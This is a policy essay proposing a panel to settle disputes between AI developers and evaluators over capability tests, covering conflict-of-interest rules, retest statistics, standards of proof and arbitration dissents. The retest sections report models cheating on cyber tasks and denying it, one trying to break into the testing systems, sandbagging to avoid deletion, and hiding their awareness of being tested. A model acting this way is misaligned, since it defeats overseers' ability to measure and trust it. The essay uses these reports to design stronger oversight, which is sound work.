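| Past employment | Jobs and consulting for developers or evaluators, and agreements limiting criticism | Whole career | Work for a party in the past five years |
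| Promised employment | Offers, applications and serious talks with developers or evaluators | One year | Any that involve a party |
| Employer's revenue | Payments from a party to the member's firm, department or laboratory | Five years | More than 2 per cent in the past year |
| Grants | Research money, travel and gifts from developers, evaluators or their main funders | Five years | A party pays for current work |
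| Computing credits | Free or discounted computing from a developer, with its market value | Five years | Current credits from a party, unless anyone can get them |
| Model access | Early or special access that the public does not have | Five years | A party could withdraw access the member still relies on |
| Close relationships | Family, partners, housemates and close friends at a party | Current | Family, a partner or a housemate works for a party |
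| Public positions | Statements about the parties, the disputed methods or AI risk | Five years; no limit for the dispute itself | A stated view on the disputed result |

Computing credits and model access need separate rows because researchers may not think of them as money. A laboratory that receives $200,000 of free computing a year depends on the developer as much as one that receives a cash grant. Early access to a model can be more valuable than either if it lets a researcher publish first. Discounts available to any academic are less worrying because the developer cannot easily take them away from one critic.

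The parties should search their own records too, as the IBA guidelines require. A candidate may not know that the developer's recruiters have put her on a shortlist, or that a foundation supporting her laboratory also supports the evaluator. ICSID already requires parties to name outsiders who pay for their case, including through a donation or grant. Under the same rule, a nonprofit evaluator would have to name the philanthropists supporting it.

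Staufer and colleagues suggest that reports can describe auditors' backgrounds without naming them, to protect their privacy. Anonymity would not work for panel members, because the parties cannot challenge someone they cannot identify. The administrator could publish the type of each tie but disclose exact sums and relatives' names only to the parties and the person who decides challenges.

### Three candidates for the worked case

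Suppose the administrator has drawn three of the five members:

- **A statistician, for the measurement seat.** She owns index funds, has spoken at the same conference as the evaluator's research director, and has written that AI test scores should come with confidence intervals. The panel can **accept** her without further questions. The funds are too diversified to matter, and her article is a general opinion that does not favour either score.
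- **A former evaluator, for one of the evaluation seats.** He left a different evaluation organisation three years ago and has published an estimate of a 20 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040. A foundation that supports the evaluator in this case also paid for one of his past projects. He should **disclose** all of this and can then sit unless a challenge succeeds. The developer might well object, but he has not commented on the disputed test and no longer depends on the foundation. If it still paid most of his salary, he should step aside.
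- **A penetration tester, for the cybersecurity seat.** She is the best-qualified of the three and has never said anything in public about AI risk. Two months ago she discussed running the developer's security testing team, although she has no offer yet. The panel should **exclude** her, because she may hope that a ruling for the developer will get her the job.

A candidate who has argued for a position in an essay can serve as an adjudicator, because the developer can read the essay and answer its arguments in the hearing. A penetration tester who hopes for a job cannot serve, even if the tester has been quiet about the issues, because the evaluator cannot counter that hope with arguments.

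### Keeping challenges from delaying a case

ICSID's procedure for challenging an arbitrator is too slow for a model release. A party has 21 days to file a challenge after the tribunal forms or after it learns of the problem. The other side then has 21 days to respond, the challenged arbitrator has five more to comment, the parties have another seven for final submissions, and whoever decides the challenge should try to do so within 30. These steps add up to 63 days after filing, but the worked case has 42 days until release. The case also stops while the challenge is pending unless the parties agree to continue.

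ICSID considered ending this automatic suspension when it revised its rules. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Will Proposed ICSID Arbitration Rule 23 Put an End to Legitimacy Concerns* (2019) reports that the change would probably have deterred tactical challenges, but critics worried that a challenged arbitrator would keep influencing the case. That concern is serious when deciding the challenge takes two months, but much less so when it takes three days.

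The roster can save time by keeping every member's disclosures up to date before any dispute begins. The administrator can then follow a short timetable:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The administrator draws five members and a reserve for each seat |
| 1 | Members and reserves update their disclosures, and the parties report what their own records show |
| 3 | Deadline for all challenges, with at most two pages about each person |
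| 4 | The other side and the challenged members reply |
| 6 | An outside decision-maker rules, with brief reasons, and reserves fill any empty seats |
| 7 | The panel begins work |

With a single deadline, a party gains no time by challenging five members one after another. The decision-maker could be a retired judge who serves one fixed term, never sits on a panel and has no part in choosing the roster. Members could resign before day 6 without giving a reason. A reserve would take over, so a party that pressured a member into leaving could not choose the replacement.

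A party that discovers a conflict later should have two days to object, and only if a reasonable search could not have revealed it earlier. The IBA guidelines similarly treat parties as knowing whatever a reasonable enquiry would have uncovered. The decision-maker would rule on the challenge within three days while the case continued. The challenged member would meanwhile stay out of deliberations, and if the challenge succeeded, the reserve, who would have been following the evidence, could take the seat immediately. The panel could not issue its ruling until the challenge was decided, so even a challenge filed on the last day would delay the ruling by at most three days.

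## Testing the disputed finding

By day 7 in the worked case, both sides have had a chance to challenge the panel. The panel has two reports, one with a score of 44 and the other with 57, and may not be able to tell which to believe even after reading them carefully. It needs a procedure for collecting better evidence, usually by having someone neutral rerun the test, and a rule for how sure it must be before it restricts a model.

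### From the question to the ruling

The panel should begin by writing a question that a test can answer. "Is the model dangerous?" is too vague. In the worked case, a better question is whether this version of the model solves an average of at least 50 of the framework's 100 tasks over repeated runs, when given the tools and number of attempts a realistic attacker would have.

The developer then has to specify the exact version to be tested. A model's name is not enough, because prompts, tools and filters also affect the score. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes identifying the whole configuration by a digest, a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them. The two sides may also have tested different versions without realising it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two forms of the same underlying model, explains that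 some biological tests used an earlier version trained not to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic expected that version's dangerous abilities to be broadly similar to the final model's but did not compare them directly.

Next, both sides hand over their methods and logs, including prompts, time limits, grading rules and the runs they abandoned. Published reports are a poor substitute, since the 20 that Staufer and colleagues scored averaged only 0.35 out of 2 for describing the testers' access and resources.

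The logs matter partly because models cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI caught all five models it tested cheating on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. UK AISI says that on one task, which its staff had accidentally made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. If the model in the worked case solved eight of the evaluator's 57 tasks by finding the answers, its score without cheating is 49. But breaking into a testing system is itself a kind of hacking, so the panel should count such runs separately instead of ignoring them.

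The panel must fix the retest plan before anyone sees new results. Otherwise each side will argue for whichever conditions favoured it. The plan should list the tasks, tools, attempts and grading rules, and specify which results would lead to which ruling. A neutral expert, paid by the panel from the levy, can publish a cryptographic hash of the plan without revealing the tasks. When the expert later releases the plan to the parties, they can compare it with the hash to check that nobody changed it.

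| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 | The panel circulates a draft question, and the developer fixes the model version |
| 9 | The panel settles the question, and both sides hand over methods and logs |
| 13 | The panel hears objections to the retest plan and then fixes it |
| 14–23 | The neutral expert runs the retest |
| 25 | Both sides receive the draft results |
| 27 | Both sides correct factual errors and comment in writing |
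| 28 | The panel questions the expert and both sides' testers together |
| 33 | The panel rules |

Ten days should be enough to run 100 automated cyber tasks. A trial of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory can take months, so a panel with a release date approaching would have to rely on existing trials or quicker substitutes.

A developer that loses may ask for another retest, and enough retests will produce a lucky result. If each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a model, ten independent retests have a 40 per cent chance of doing so at least once. deVadoss considers halving the permitted chance of error each time (2.5 per cent, then 1.25 per cent and so on), which keeps the total below 5 per cent but eventually leaves an acceptable system almost no chance of passing. A simpler rule would allow one retest per version, and another only if someone finds a specific error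 in the first. The developer should also have to show that a "new" version differs in a way that could plausibly lower its score.

### What the scores of 44 and 57 show

If each side had tested the model on its own random sample of 100 tasks, the standard error of each score would be √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100), or about 5 points. The 95 per cent intervals would be roughly 34 to 54 for the developer's score and 47 to 67 for the evaluator's. Both include the threshold of 50, so neither result alone would rule out a true score on the other side of it.

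The scores differ by 13 points, with a standard error of about 7, so the gap is 1.85 standard errors. If both tests drew out the model's ability equally well, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6 per cent of the time (*p* ≈ 0.06). This is not the probability that the model is below the threshold. Even a much smaller *p*-value would show only that the two tests differ, and the panel would still have to decide which was fairer.

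But both sides used the same 100 tasks, so their samples are not independent. A paired analysis ignores the tasks on which the two tests agree and looks at those on which they split. If the model solved *b* tasks only in the evaluator's test and *c* only in the developer's, the gap in standard errors is approximately

(*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

The same two totals can then provide very different amounts of evidence:

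| Solved only in the evaluator's test | Solved only in the developer's test | Gap in standard errors | Approximate *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 | 3.6 | 0.0003 |
| 20 | 7 | 2.5 | 0.01 |
| 32 | 19 | 1.8 | 0.07 |

In the top row, the evaluator's test succeeded on every task the developer's did and on 13 more, which is hard to attribute to luck. In the bottom row, the results vary so much from task to task that luck could explain the gap. The panel can find out which row the dispute most resembles as soon as the parties exchange logs, before it pays for a retest.

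Repeating each test would reduce the remaining uncertainty. The framework specifies these 100 tasks, so the panel does not have to treat them as a sample of all possible tasks, and only random variation between runs matters. The 95 per cent margin is at most about 9.7 points for one run, 5.6 for the average of three and 3.1 for the average of ten. If the averages stayed at 44 and 57, three runs of each test would be enough to keep both margins clear of 50. The true margins would probably be smaller, because a model always solves some tasks and never solves others.

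Rerunning these 100 tasks would not settle a disagreement about whether they represent hacking ability in general. The expert would need a random sample of about 1,070 tasks from a broad population to estimate the score on that population to within 3 points.

### Why more runs cannot settle elicitation

Running a test ten times and averaging the scores reduces the effect of luck. This is different from giving the model ten attempts at each task and counting the best one, which changes what the test measures. If the model averages 44 under the developer's conditions and 57 under the evaluator's, a thousand runs of each would confirm that both sides had reported their results accurately, but they would still disagree about which conditions were fair.

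The neutral expert can narrow this disagreement by testing several levels of elicitation. Suppose the model averages 44 with one attempt per task, 49 with three, 52 with five and 57 with ten. The parties then only have to argue about whether an attacker could make four or five attempts, because the ruling changes between three attempts and five.

The panel should use the threat model to choose the fair level before it sees this curve. A criminal with a week and a rented server could try many times to break into a neglected computer, but might get only one try at a network whose owner would notice a failure. The panel can also ask what the attempts would cost, whether the tools are publicly available, and whether a hint contains information the attacker would lack. It should allow for techniques that people are likely to discover soon after release, especially if the developer plans to publish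 the weights, which it could not take back.

A higher effort setting does not always improve a model's performance. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business task, at "high" effort rather than at the maximum setting. The plan should therefore include several effort settings and specify in advance whether the best result counts.

### Models that recognise a test

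A retest could repeat an error in the original tests if the model behaves differently when it notices a test. Models now often notice when they are being tested. The think tank IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer evaluations (72 per cent) but disclosed its awareness more often (11 per cent). If a transcript does not mention testing, a panel therefore cannot conclude that the model was unaware of it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months.

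It is less clear how much this awareness changes what models do. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. However, a correct description of what the test measured shifted its success rate substantially in one direction, and an incorrect description shifted it in the other.

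Another experiment found that adding one sentence had a large effect. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when it was told in an added sentence that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The older Fable 5.1 took it in 57 per cent of runs without the sentence and 53 per cent with it. The post describes its results as tentative, and they come from one environment. They may not conflict with OpenAI's, since the added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

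Both experiments concern how models choose to behave, whereas the worked case concerns what a model can do. A capability test can mislead if the model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately does badly. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers but then failed the test on purpose to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 2,440 transcripts from Mythos 5's dangerous-capability tests, using another Claude model to flag suspicious ones. Researchers reviewed nine transcripts. In two, a version trained not to refuse had reasoned that it should not try too hard to help its designs evade DNA-order screening. In six it considered refusing but went ahead, and in one the model declined to game the benchmark.

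Anthropic concluded that this tendency probably did not significantly affect its results. That seems reasonable for the transcripts it examined, but the check depends partly on models writing down their intentions. Apollo Research (2026) warns that more capable models will probably be better at hiding their awareness of a test. This strengthens the case for letting the neutral expert examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

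Evidence from a model's internal signals is not yet conclusive about whether awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Anthropic weakened signals inside Mythos 5 that seemed to represent being tested. When it weakened one of these signals, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved somewhat more. But weakening some unrelated signals as a control affected misbehaviour by a comparable or smaller amount, and Anthropic's three ways of measuring awareness agreed only weakly. A panel should treat such measurements as a reason to investigate, not use them in a formula to adjust the score.

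In the worked case, the expert could run the 100 tasks in two versions, one that looks like a benchmark and one that looks like ordinary security work. A higher score in the second version would suggest sandbagging. Any new tasks should also be kept secret and off the internet. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

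A stronger method exists for disputes about behaviour after release. deVadoss suggests that an auditor secretly choose a random sample of real requests, publish a sealed record of the choice before the requests arrive, and check the outcomes later. A model cannot behave better on the audited requests if it cannot tell which ones they are. The method has been tried only on synthetic data, and it would rarely help with a capability dispute, because ordinary users seldom ask for a complete cyberattack.

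### Filters that hide ability

An evaluator can also underestimate a model because a developer's safeguard weakens its answers. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 with a safeguard that did this for requests about building frontier AI models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original system card, which lists changing the user's prompt and steering the model's internal signals among the methods. The cybersecurity and biology safeguards notified users when they took effect, but this one did not.

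Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the former White House adviser Dean Ball called the policy "secret sabotage" and the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called it anti-science. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. Flagged requests now either go to an older model, Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user, or are refused with a reason. The company explained in a statement (quoted in Willison, 2026) that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it, while an invisible one could be narrower and ready sooner.

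Anthropic had estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The effect on ordinary users would be small, but a test of whether a model can automate AI research would consist largely of the requests the safeguard targeted. An outside evaluator with ordinary access could have scored the weakened answers and reported, in good faith, that the model was below the threshold.

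Even visible filters can change a score greatly. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's filters blocked. When the testing company Vals AI counted those refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56 per cent. Neither figure measures the underlying model's ability, because the first includes another model's answers and the second counts refusals as wrong answers. The panel should check for filters before it checks for sandbagging, because the developer knows which filters it installed.

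The developer should sign a list of every filter, fallback and hidden intervention, and give the neutral expert a version of the model with none of them active. The expert can run some tasks on both this version and the public one to check the list. If the framework's threshold concerns the model's underlying ability, only results from the version without these interventions count. Results from the public version help answer whether the safeguards work.

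### How much the grader matters

Some tests, such as those that ask for a written plan for growing a virus, need a person or another AI to judge the answers. The judge's freedom affects how consistent the scores are. Epstein (2026) tested this in *Thumb on the scale* with 378 actions from an AI-refereed wargame. The dice rolls stayed the same, so an outcome could change only if the judge set a different target. On a second run, AI judges changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes when they could adjust a target from a rulebook, and 14 to 16 per cent when they set the target themselves.

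Overall totals can hide these reversals. A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but most of the changes cancelled out, so the number of passes moved by only 8. Even a small net change matters when a score is close to a threshold. If regrading reversed 15 of 100 results, each equally likely to go up or down, the total would typically move by about √15, or 4 tasks, which could take a score of 47 past a threshold of 50. With 5 reversals, the total would typically move by about 2 tasks.

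Epstein measured consistency, not accuracy, and has not yet shown that AI evaluations behave like wargames. Even so, an expert can easily grade everything twice and report how many results changed. The plan should give judges a detailed scoring guide, hide which side's test produced each answer, and send the disputed answers to human specialists. Someone other than the guide's author should also apply it.

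### Secrets, hazards and refused access

A panel's access order has to protect both sides, because the retest requires information that neither wants to publish. A developer may worry about its model's weights, training methods and filters, and an evaluator about its private tasks. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days.

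The expert could run the retest on computers that the developer provides but cannot monitor, and delete the evaluator's tasks afterwards. The weights would not have to leave the developer's control. For especially sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI summarise information that is too sensitive to share. A summary is acceptable for background facts, but somebody on the panel should read the disputed result in the original, because an AI summary would add another model whose errors the parties might dispute.

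Hazardous tests need physical and technical security as well as confidentiality. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after Mythos 5 acted against real people. Its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes the institute made before resuming most of its work: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of test design. The neutral expert should meet the same conditions, even though realistic hacking tests often need some internet access. An isolated copy of a real network is usually safer.

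For biology, the expert can sometimes replace a dangerous task with a beneficial one that needs similar skills. Anthropic paired six biologists with AI specialists and asked each pair to use Mythos 5 to design a defence for crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three pairs without a specialist in plant disease outperformed all three pairs with one, which suggests that the model made up for the missing expertise. Six pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but a panel could repeat the exercise with more people without asking anybody to design a weapon. Using a harmless task also avoids refusals by the model.

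If some dangerous details are unavoidable, at least two panel members with different backgrounds should read them and write a summary for the others. Each party's cleared representative should be able to comment on that summary, so that the members who read the details cannot decide the case on evidence nobody else has checked.

A developer may still refuse access. Brundage and colleagues would let an auditor draw an adverse inference from an unjustified refusal, and arbitration tribunals commonly do the same when a party withholds a document without a good explanation. How strong the inference should be depends on how often innocent developers would also refuse. Suppose the panel initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the model is above the threshold. If developers with such models refuse 60 per cent of the time and other developers 20 per cent, a refusal raises the probability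 to

(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 56 per cent

If the panel first offers secure access that removes any legitimate concern, innocent developers have less reason to refuse. If only 5 per cent of them still do, a refusal raises the probability to about 84 per cent. The panel should therefore offer a secure alternative and warn the developer before drawing any inference from a refusal, and it should limit that inference to what the missing evidence would have shown. Withholding logs of extra attempts, for example, is a reason to doubt the developer's choice of elicitation, but not its honesty about everything else.

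The same rule must apply to evaluators. If the evaluator refuses to show how it obtained 57, even to the neutral expert, the panel should give that score little or no weight.

### How sure the panel must be

Even a good retest may leave doubt, so the panel needs a standard of proof: the probability of crossing the threshold above which it must restrict the model. As the discussion of members' opinions showed, the right probability depends on which mistake is worse. If *R* is the loss from restricting a model that is really below the threshold and *C* is the loss from clearing one that is above it, the panel should restrict the model when the probability that it is above exceeds

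*R* / (*R* + *C*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the standard is the "more likely than not" rule of most civil courts. If wrongly clearing a model is nine times as bad, the standard is 10 per cent. The formula assumes that correct decisions cause no loss and that a restriction prevents the whole loss. If the restriction would prevent only half of it, because attackers could use another model, the panel should halve *C*, which raises the standard to about 18 per cent.

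A low standard can change the result of the worked case without any new evidence. Assume that the developer's conditions are fair and that, before the test, every score was equally plausible. A single score of 44 then leaves about an 11 per cent chance that the model's true average is at least 50. Under a 10 per cent standard, the panel would have to restrict the model on the developer's own result, although a score of 43 would have cleared it. Under the evaluator's conditions, a single score of 57 puts the same chance at about 92 per cent.

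If ten runs of each test produced the same averages, those probabilities would be below 1 per cent and above 99 per cent. The ruling would then depend almost entirely on which conditions were fair. That depends mainly on what the framework means and who the likely attacker is, so the panel should decide it on the best reading of the text and the threat model. It should not apply the 10 per cent standard to the wording, because almost any unclear phrase has at least a 10 per cent chance of meaning what the evaluator says it means.

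Mythos 5 shows how much the standard could matter. One of Anthropic's biological thresholds is whether a model can substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of weapon. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models and thought that the model might already replace such experts in a few areas. A panel could reasonably agree with Anthropic under a 50 per cent standard, but under a 10 per cent standard it would probably have found that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic was also unsure about the lower threshold, for known weapons, but was more cautious there and treated the model as having crossed it. Although it judged the higher threshold uncrossed, it added safeguards to the public version, which reduced the harm a wrong decision could do.

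### Who sets the ratio and who bears the burden

Nobody can measure *R* and *C* precisely, and small changes in the assumptions can have a large effect on the standard. Suppose that wrongly delaying a model costs the developer and its customers $50 million, and that wrongly clearing it adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a cyberattack that does $450 billion of damage. Then *C* is $450 million and the standard is 10 per cent. Experts could easily disagree about the added chance by a factor of ten. If it is 1 in 10,000, *C* falls to $45 million and the standard rises to 53 per cent.

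The panel should therefore not choose the ratio during a case, when its members would know which side each choice favoured. Developers should not set it alone either, because they bear most of the losses from a delay but only part of the damage from an attack. Evaluators have the opposite problem, since a missed danger could ruin their reputation while a needless delay does them little harm. A legislature is the best body to set the ratio because it can weigh losses to people outside the dispute. Until a legislature does so, the contract that creates the panel should specify a standard for each type of harm, and the roster's council, which includes likely victims, should approve it.

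A 10 per cent standard will also restrict some models that are below the threshold. If the panel's probabilities are accurate, this will be true of nine out of ten models that it restricts at exactly 10 per cent. That may be acceptable when the restriction is an extra filter that takes two weeks to build, but much less so when it keeps a useful medical model off the market for a year. The standard should therefore be lower for safeguards that are easy to build and reverse than for a ban.

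The burden of proof determines who loses when evidence is missing. The evaluator should first have to present a documented, above-threshold result that the neutral expert can reproduce, so that it can't delay a release on suspicion alone. The burden should then pass to the developer, which holds the model and most of the records and can usually produce the missing evidence more easily. In the worked case, a reproduced score of 57 would meet the evaluator's burden, and the developer would have to show that the conditions were unrealistic or that the model had cheated.

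Developers cannot prove that a model lacks an ability in general, since someone could always find a better prompt, but the panel would ask only about the conditions in the retest plan. Under a 10 per cent standard, the developer would have to show that the model is at least 90 per cent likely to be below 50 under those conditions, and enough runs can show this if its average really is 44. If the experiment that would resolve the case cannot be finished before the deadline, and the developer did not cause the delay, the panel should name the experiment, rule on the evidence it has, and specify what result would justify reopening the case.

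## Votes, written reasons and dissents

The panel's five members may still disagree after a good retest, so its rules should settle in advance how much of the disagreement becomes public. The ICSID Convention expressly allows arbitrators to attach dissents to an award, but most commercial arbitration rules do not mention dissents. Arbitrators deliberate in private, so dissents are among the few visible signs of how arbitrators appointed by the parties behave.

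### Who writes dissents

In 2009 the Dutch arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg surveyed about 150 investment awards and decisions. Party-appointed arbitrators had written separate opinions in 34 of them, and he recounts in *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent* (2015) that all 34 opinions came from the losing side's appointee. In *Qualified Investment Arbitrators?*, he complains of "mandatory dissent", arbitrators' practice of writing an opinion whenever the side that appointed them loses. He adds that some "serial dissenters" get all their appointments from investors, or all of them from states.

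Later counts show the same pattern, but less strongly. The Chinese article *论国际投资仲裁中的异议意见制度* (傅 [Fu], 2024) lists 21 dissents from 2009 to 2021, all by the appointee of the side that lost on the disputed point. Fu does not present the list as complete, so it cannot show how rare exceptions are. A separate study of 117 dissents by 87 arbitrators did find exceptions, though the losing side's appointees dissented about three times as often as other arbitrators. The number of dissents was not significantly linked to the arbitrators' nationality or gender, or to whether an investor or a state had appointed them.

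Legal training does not seem to explain the pattern. Kapeliuk (2022), in *Dissents in Investment Arbitration*, found no relationship between arbitrators' legal backgrounds and how often they dissent, even though courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States often publish dissents, while civil-law courts traditionally issue a single judgment. She regards this as some support for the view that dissents come mainly from the arbitrator's relationship with the appointing party. But the arbitrator could be loyal to that party or could already have shared its views.

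### Why the pattern does not prove bias

Rogers questions the count. If, as Brower and Rosenberg argue, five of the 34 opinions did not really favour the appointing party, the share that did falls from 100 to 85 per cent. Van den Berg's survey also mentions at least seven dissents by arbitrators whom neither party had appointed. The sample is large enough to rule out chance, although Rogers suggests it may not be. If the winner's and the loser's appointees were equally likely to dissent, the loser's appointees would write 29 or more of the 34 dissents in only about one in 50,000 such surveys.

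The appointees therefore do lean towards the side that chose them. But a moderate lean is enough to produce a very lopsided count. Imagine that in contested cases each appointee votes for the appointing side with probability *q*, and that the chair is equally likely to vote either way. The loser's appointee dissents alone only if both appointees vote for their own side. The winner's appointee dissents alone only if both vote against their own side. Among dissents by party appointees, the share from the losing side is then

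*q*² / (*q*² + (1 − *q*)²)

The share is 69 per cent if *q* is 60 per cent, 94 per cent if *q* is 80 per cent, and 98 per cent if *q* is 87.5 per cent. With a share of 98 per cent, a survey of 34 dissents would have about an even chance of finding no exceptions.

The formula works the same way whether an adjudicator's lean comes from affiliation or selection. As Rogers points out, if appointees often dissented in favour of the other side, the parties would be choosing very badly. The randomised experiment on legal costs is better evidence of loyalty, because the parties in it had not chosen anyone.

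Published dissents also leave out silent disagreement. If an arbitrator thinks the party that appointed her should have lost, but her colleagues rule for it, she can sign the award without dissenting. She might keep quiet out of loyalty, or because she sees no point in writing an opinion that will embarrass the winner.

### Brower's reply and van den Berg's answer

Brower and Rosenberg reply that dissents are too rare to be worrying. By their count, 22 per cent of the decisions in van den Berg's survey had a dissent, and 12 per cent did in 2010, compared with 62 per cent at the US Supreme Court.

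Van den Berg answers that the parties to a case do not appoint Supreme Court judges. He prefers a comparison with commercial arbitration, where about 8 per cent of cases have dissents. Rogers offers other benchmarks, such as 10 per cent for published decisions of three-judge American appeals panels and 42 per cent for the judgments that did most to develop the European Court of Human Rights' law. None of these rates explains why the dissents that do appear all favour one side, which is van den Berg's main question. The low rate of dissent is stronger evidence against his claim about "mandatory" dissents, since nearly every decision has a loser and most losers' appointees write no dissent.

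The two sides also disagree about whether dissents on small points matter. In *Wena v. Egypt*, Egypt's appointee agreed with all of the award except the quarterly compounding of interest. Brower and Rosenberg consider such opinions harmless, and Rogers thinks this one may have helped Egypt accept the result, because it showed that Egypt's own appointee agreed with nearly everything. Van den Berg asks why anyone would dissent on such a small point.

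Brower and Rosenberg's main explanation for dissents is a "shared outlook" between party and appointee. Van den Berg accepts that this may account for some dissents but doubts that it can explain all of them, and he calls the phrase a "doubtful euphemism". The calculation above suggests that a shared outlook could explain nearly all of them if parties choose their arbitrators well.

Neither Brower nor van den Berg is a disinterested observer. Brower has written more dissents than anyone else in Peinhardt and Miller's data. Van den Berg chaired the tribunal in *Thunderbird v. Mexico*, where a colleague wrote a dissent that Brower and Rosenberg cite as useful. Van den Berg wants party appointees to stop dissenting until the way parties choose arbitrators changes.

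### Whether dissenting leads to more work

Peinhardt and Miller also used their data on arbitrators' careers to examine what happens after a dissent. The data cover 4,472 appointments from 1993 onwards, in investment cases that had ended in a decision rather than a settlement by 2022. About 14 per cent of the cases had a dissent. Most arbitrators never dissented, and 68 did so only once, so the study compares arbitrators' roles after a first dissent with all other appointments. It controls for the arbitrator's gender, country and professional background, and for the year and rules of the case.

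| Role in a later case | Change after a first dissent, in percentage points | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Investor's appointee | +11 | 1 to 22 |
| State's appointee | +28 | 13 to 42 |
| Chair | −17 | −23 to −10 |
| Investor's lawyer | −10 | −14 to −6 |
| State's lawyer | −8 | −14 to −2 |
| Expert witness | −4 | −6 to −1 |

The direction of the dissent also matters. An arbitrator's probability of serving as an investor's appointee was 19 percentage points higher after a dissent in favour of an investor, and the probability of serving as a state's appointee was 27 points higher after a dissent in favour of a state. Arbitrators who had dissented in either direction tended to work less as chairs. Peinhardt and Miller conclude that dissents show future appointers where an arbitrator's sympathies lie, but somewhat damage the arbitrator's reputation for neutrality and for working well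 with colleagues.

The changes in the table add up to zero because the model predicts which role a person fills in a case, given that the person appears in it. The model cannot show whether dissenters get more work overall. They may even earn less, since lawyers' fees can be much higher than arbitrators' fees.

Peinhardt and Miller acknowledge that these correlations cannot separate the effect of a dissent from the effects of the dissenter's existing reputation or the strategies of the law firms that choose arbitrators. Investors probably knew Brower's views, and states probably knew Brigitte Stern's, before either first dissented. Career stage could also explain part of the fall in legal work, because people can dissent only once they have become arbitrators, and by then many have given up working as counsel. It would not explain the fall in chairing, because experienced arbitrators would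 normally chair more often.

The coding is also coarse. Peinhardt and Miller had to judge which side each opinion favoured on balance, and sometimes whether it concerned jurisdiction or the merits. By their count, 70 per cent of first dissents by investors' appointees favoured investors, and 76 per cent of those by states' appointees favoured states. Both figures are well below van den Berg's 100 per cent, a gap Peinhardt and Miller attribute to different cases or different coding. The 27-point estimate for states is based on at most 36 first dissents.

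Dissents suddenly became much rarer in cases filed after 2015. Missing data may explain some of the decline, because cases unfinished in 2022 are excluded and cases with dissents may take longer, but that should have produced a gradual decline. The mix of arbitration rules and the arbitrators' backgrounds did not change enough at that time to explain it. The incentive to advertise may have weakened since then, so the older pattern is an uncertain guide to current behaviour. The findings are also hard to reconcile with Rao's result that arbitrators vote against their reputations.

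The main lesson for an AI panel is that the way members are appointed affects their incentives to dissent. Titi (2018), in *Investment Arbitration and the Controverted Right of the Arbitrator*, expects dissents to work in investment arbitration much as they do in international courts, but with differences that depend on how adjudicators are appointed. If an administrator draws the panel's members by lot for single terms, dissenting cannot help a member get appointed to another case. A member might still dissent to impress a future employer, which is another reason for the paid one-year ban on joining a developer or evaluator.

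### What dissents are good for

A dissent can improve the majority's reasoning if the majority sees it in time, because they then have to answer its best points or change their minds. This is especially useful when several members share a mistaken belief about testing. Van den Berg doubts that dissents often help in practice. Sometimes the majority revises its award to answer a draft dissent, and the dissenter then publishes a different one. In *Siemens v. Argentina*, the tribunal called its award unanimous, but one member issued a separate opinion two weeks later. Fu mentions a member of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal who dissented five months after the award, and a 173-page dissent from a 107-page award in *Lemire v. Ukraine*. A deadline and a page limit for dissents would prevent most of these problems.

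Dissents can also help a reviewing body find faults in a decision. In *Klöckner v. Cameroon*, the losing company's appointee dissented, and a committee later annulled the award on much the same grounds. If the committee was right, the dissenter had found a real fault, though Fu counts this as a harm because the dissent encouraged the challenge. *CME v. Czech Republic* is a better example of harm. The state's appointee accused his colleagues of shutting him out of the deliberations and encouraged the state to challenge the award. All three arbitrators had to testify in a Swedish court, which upheld the award.

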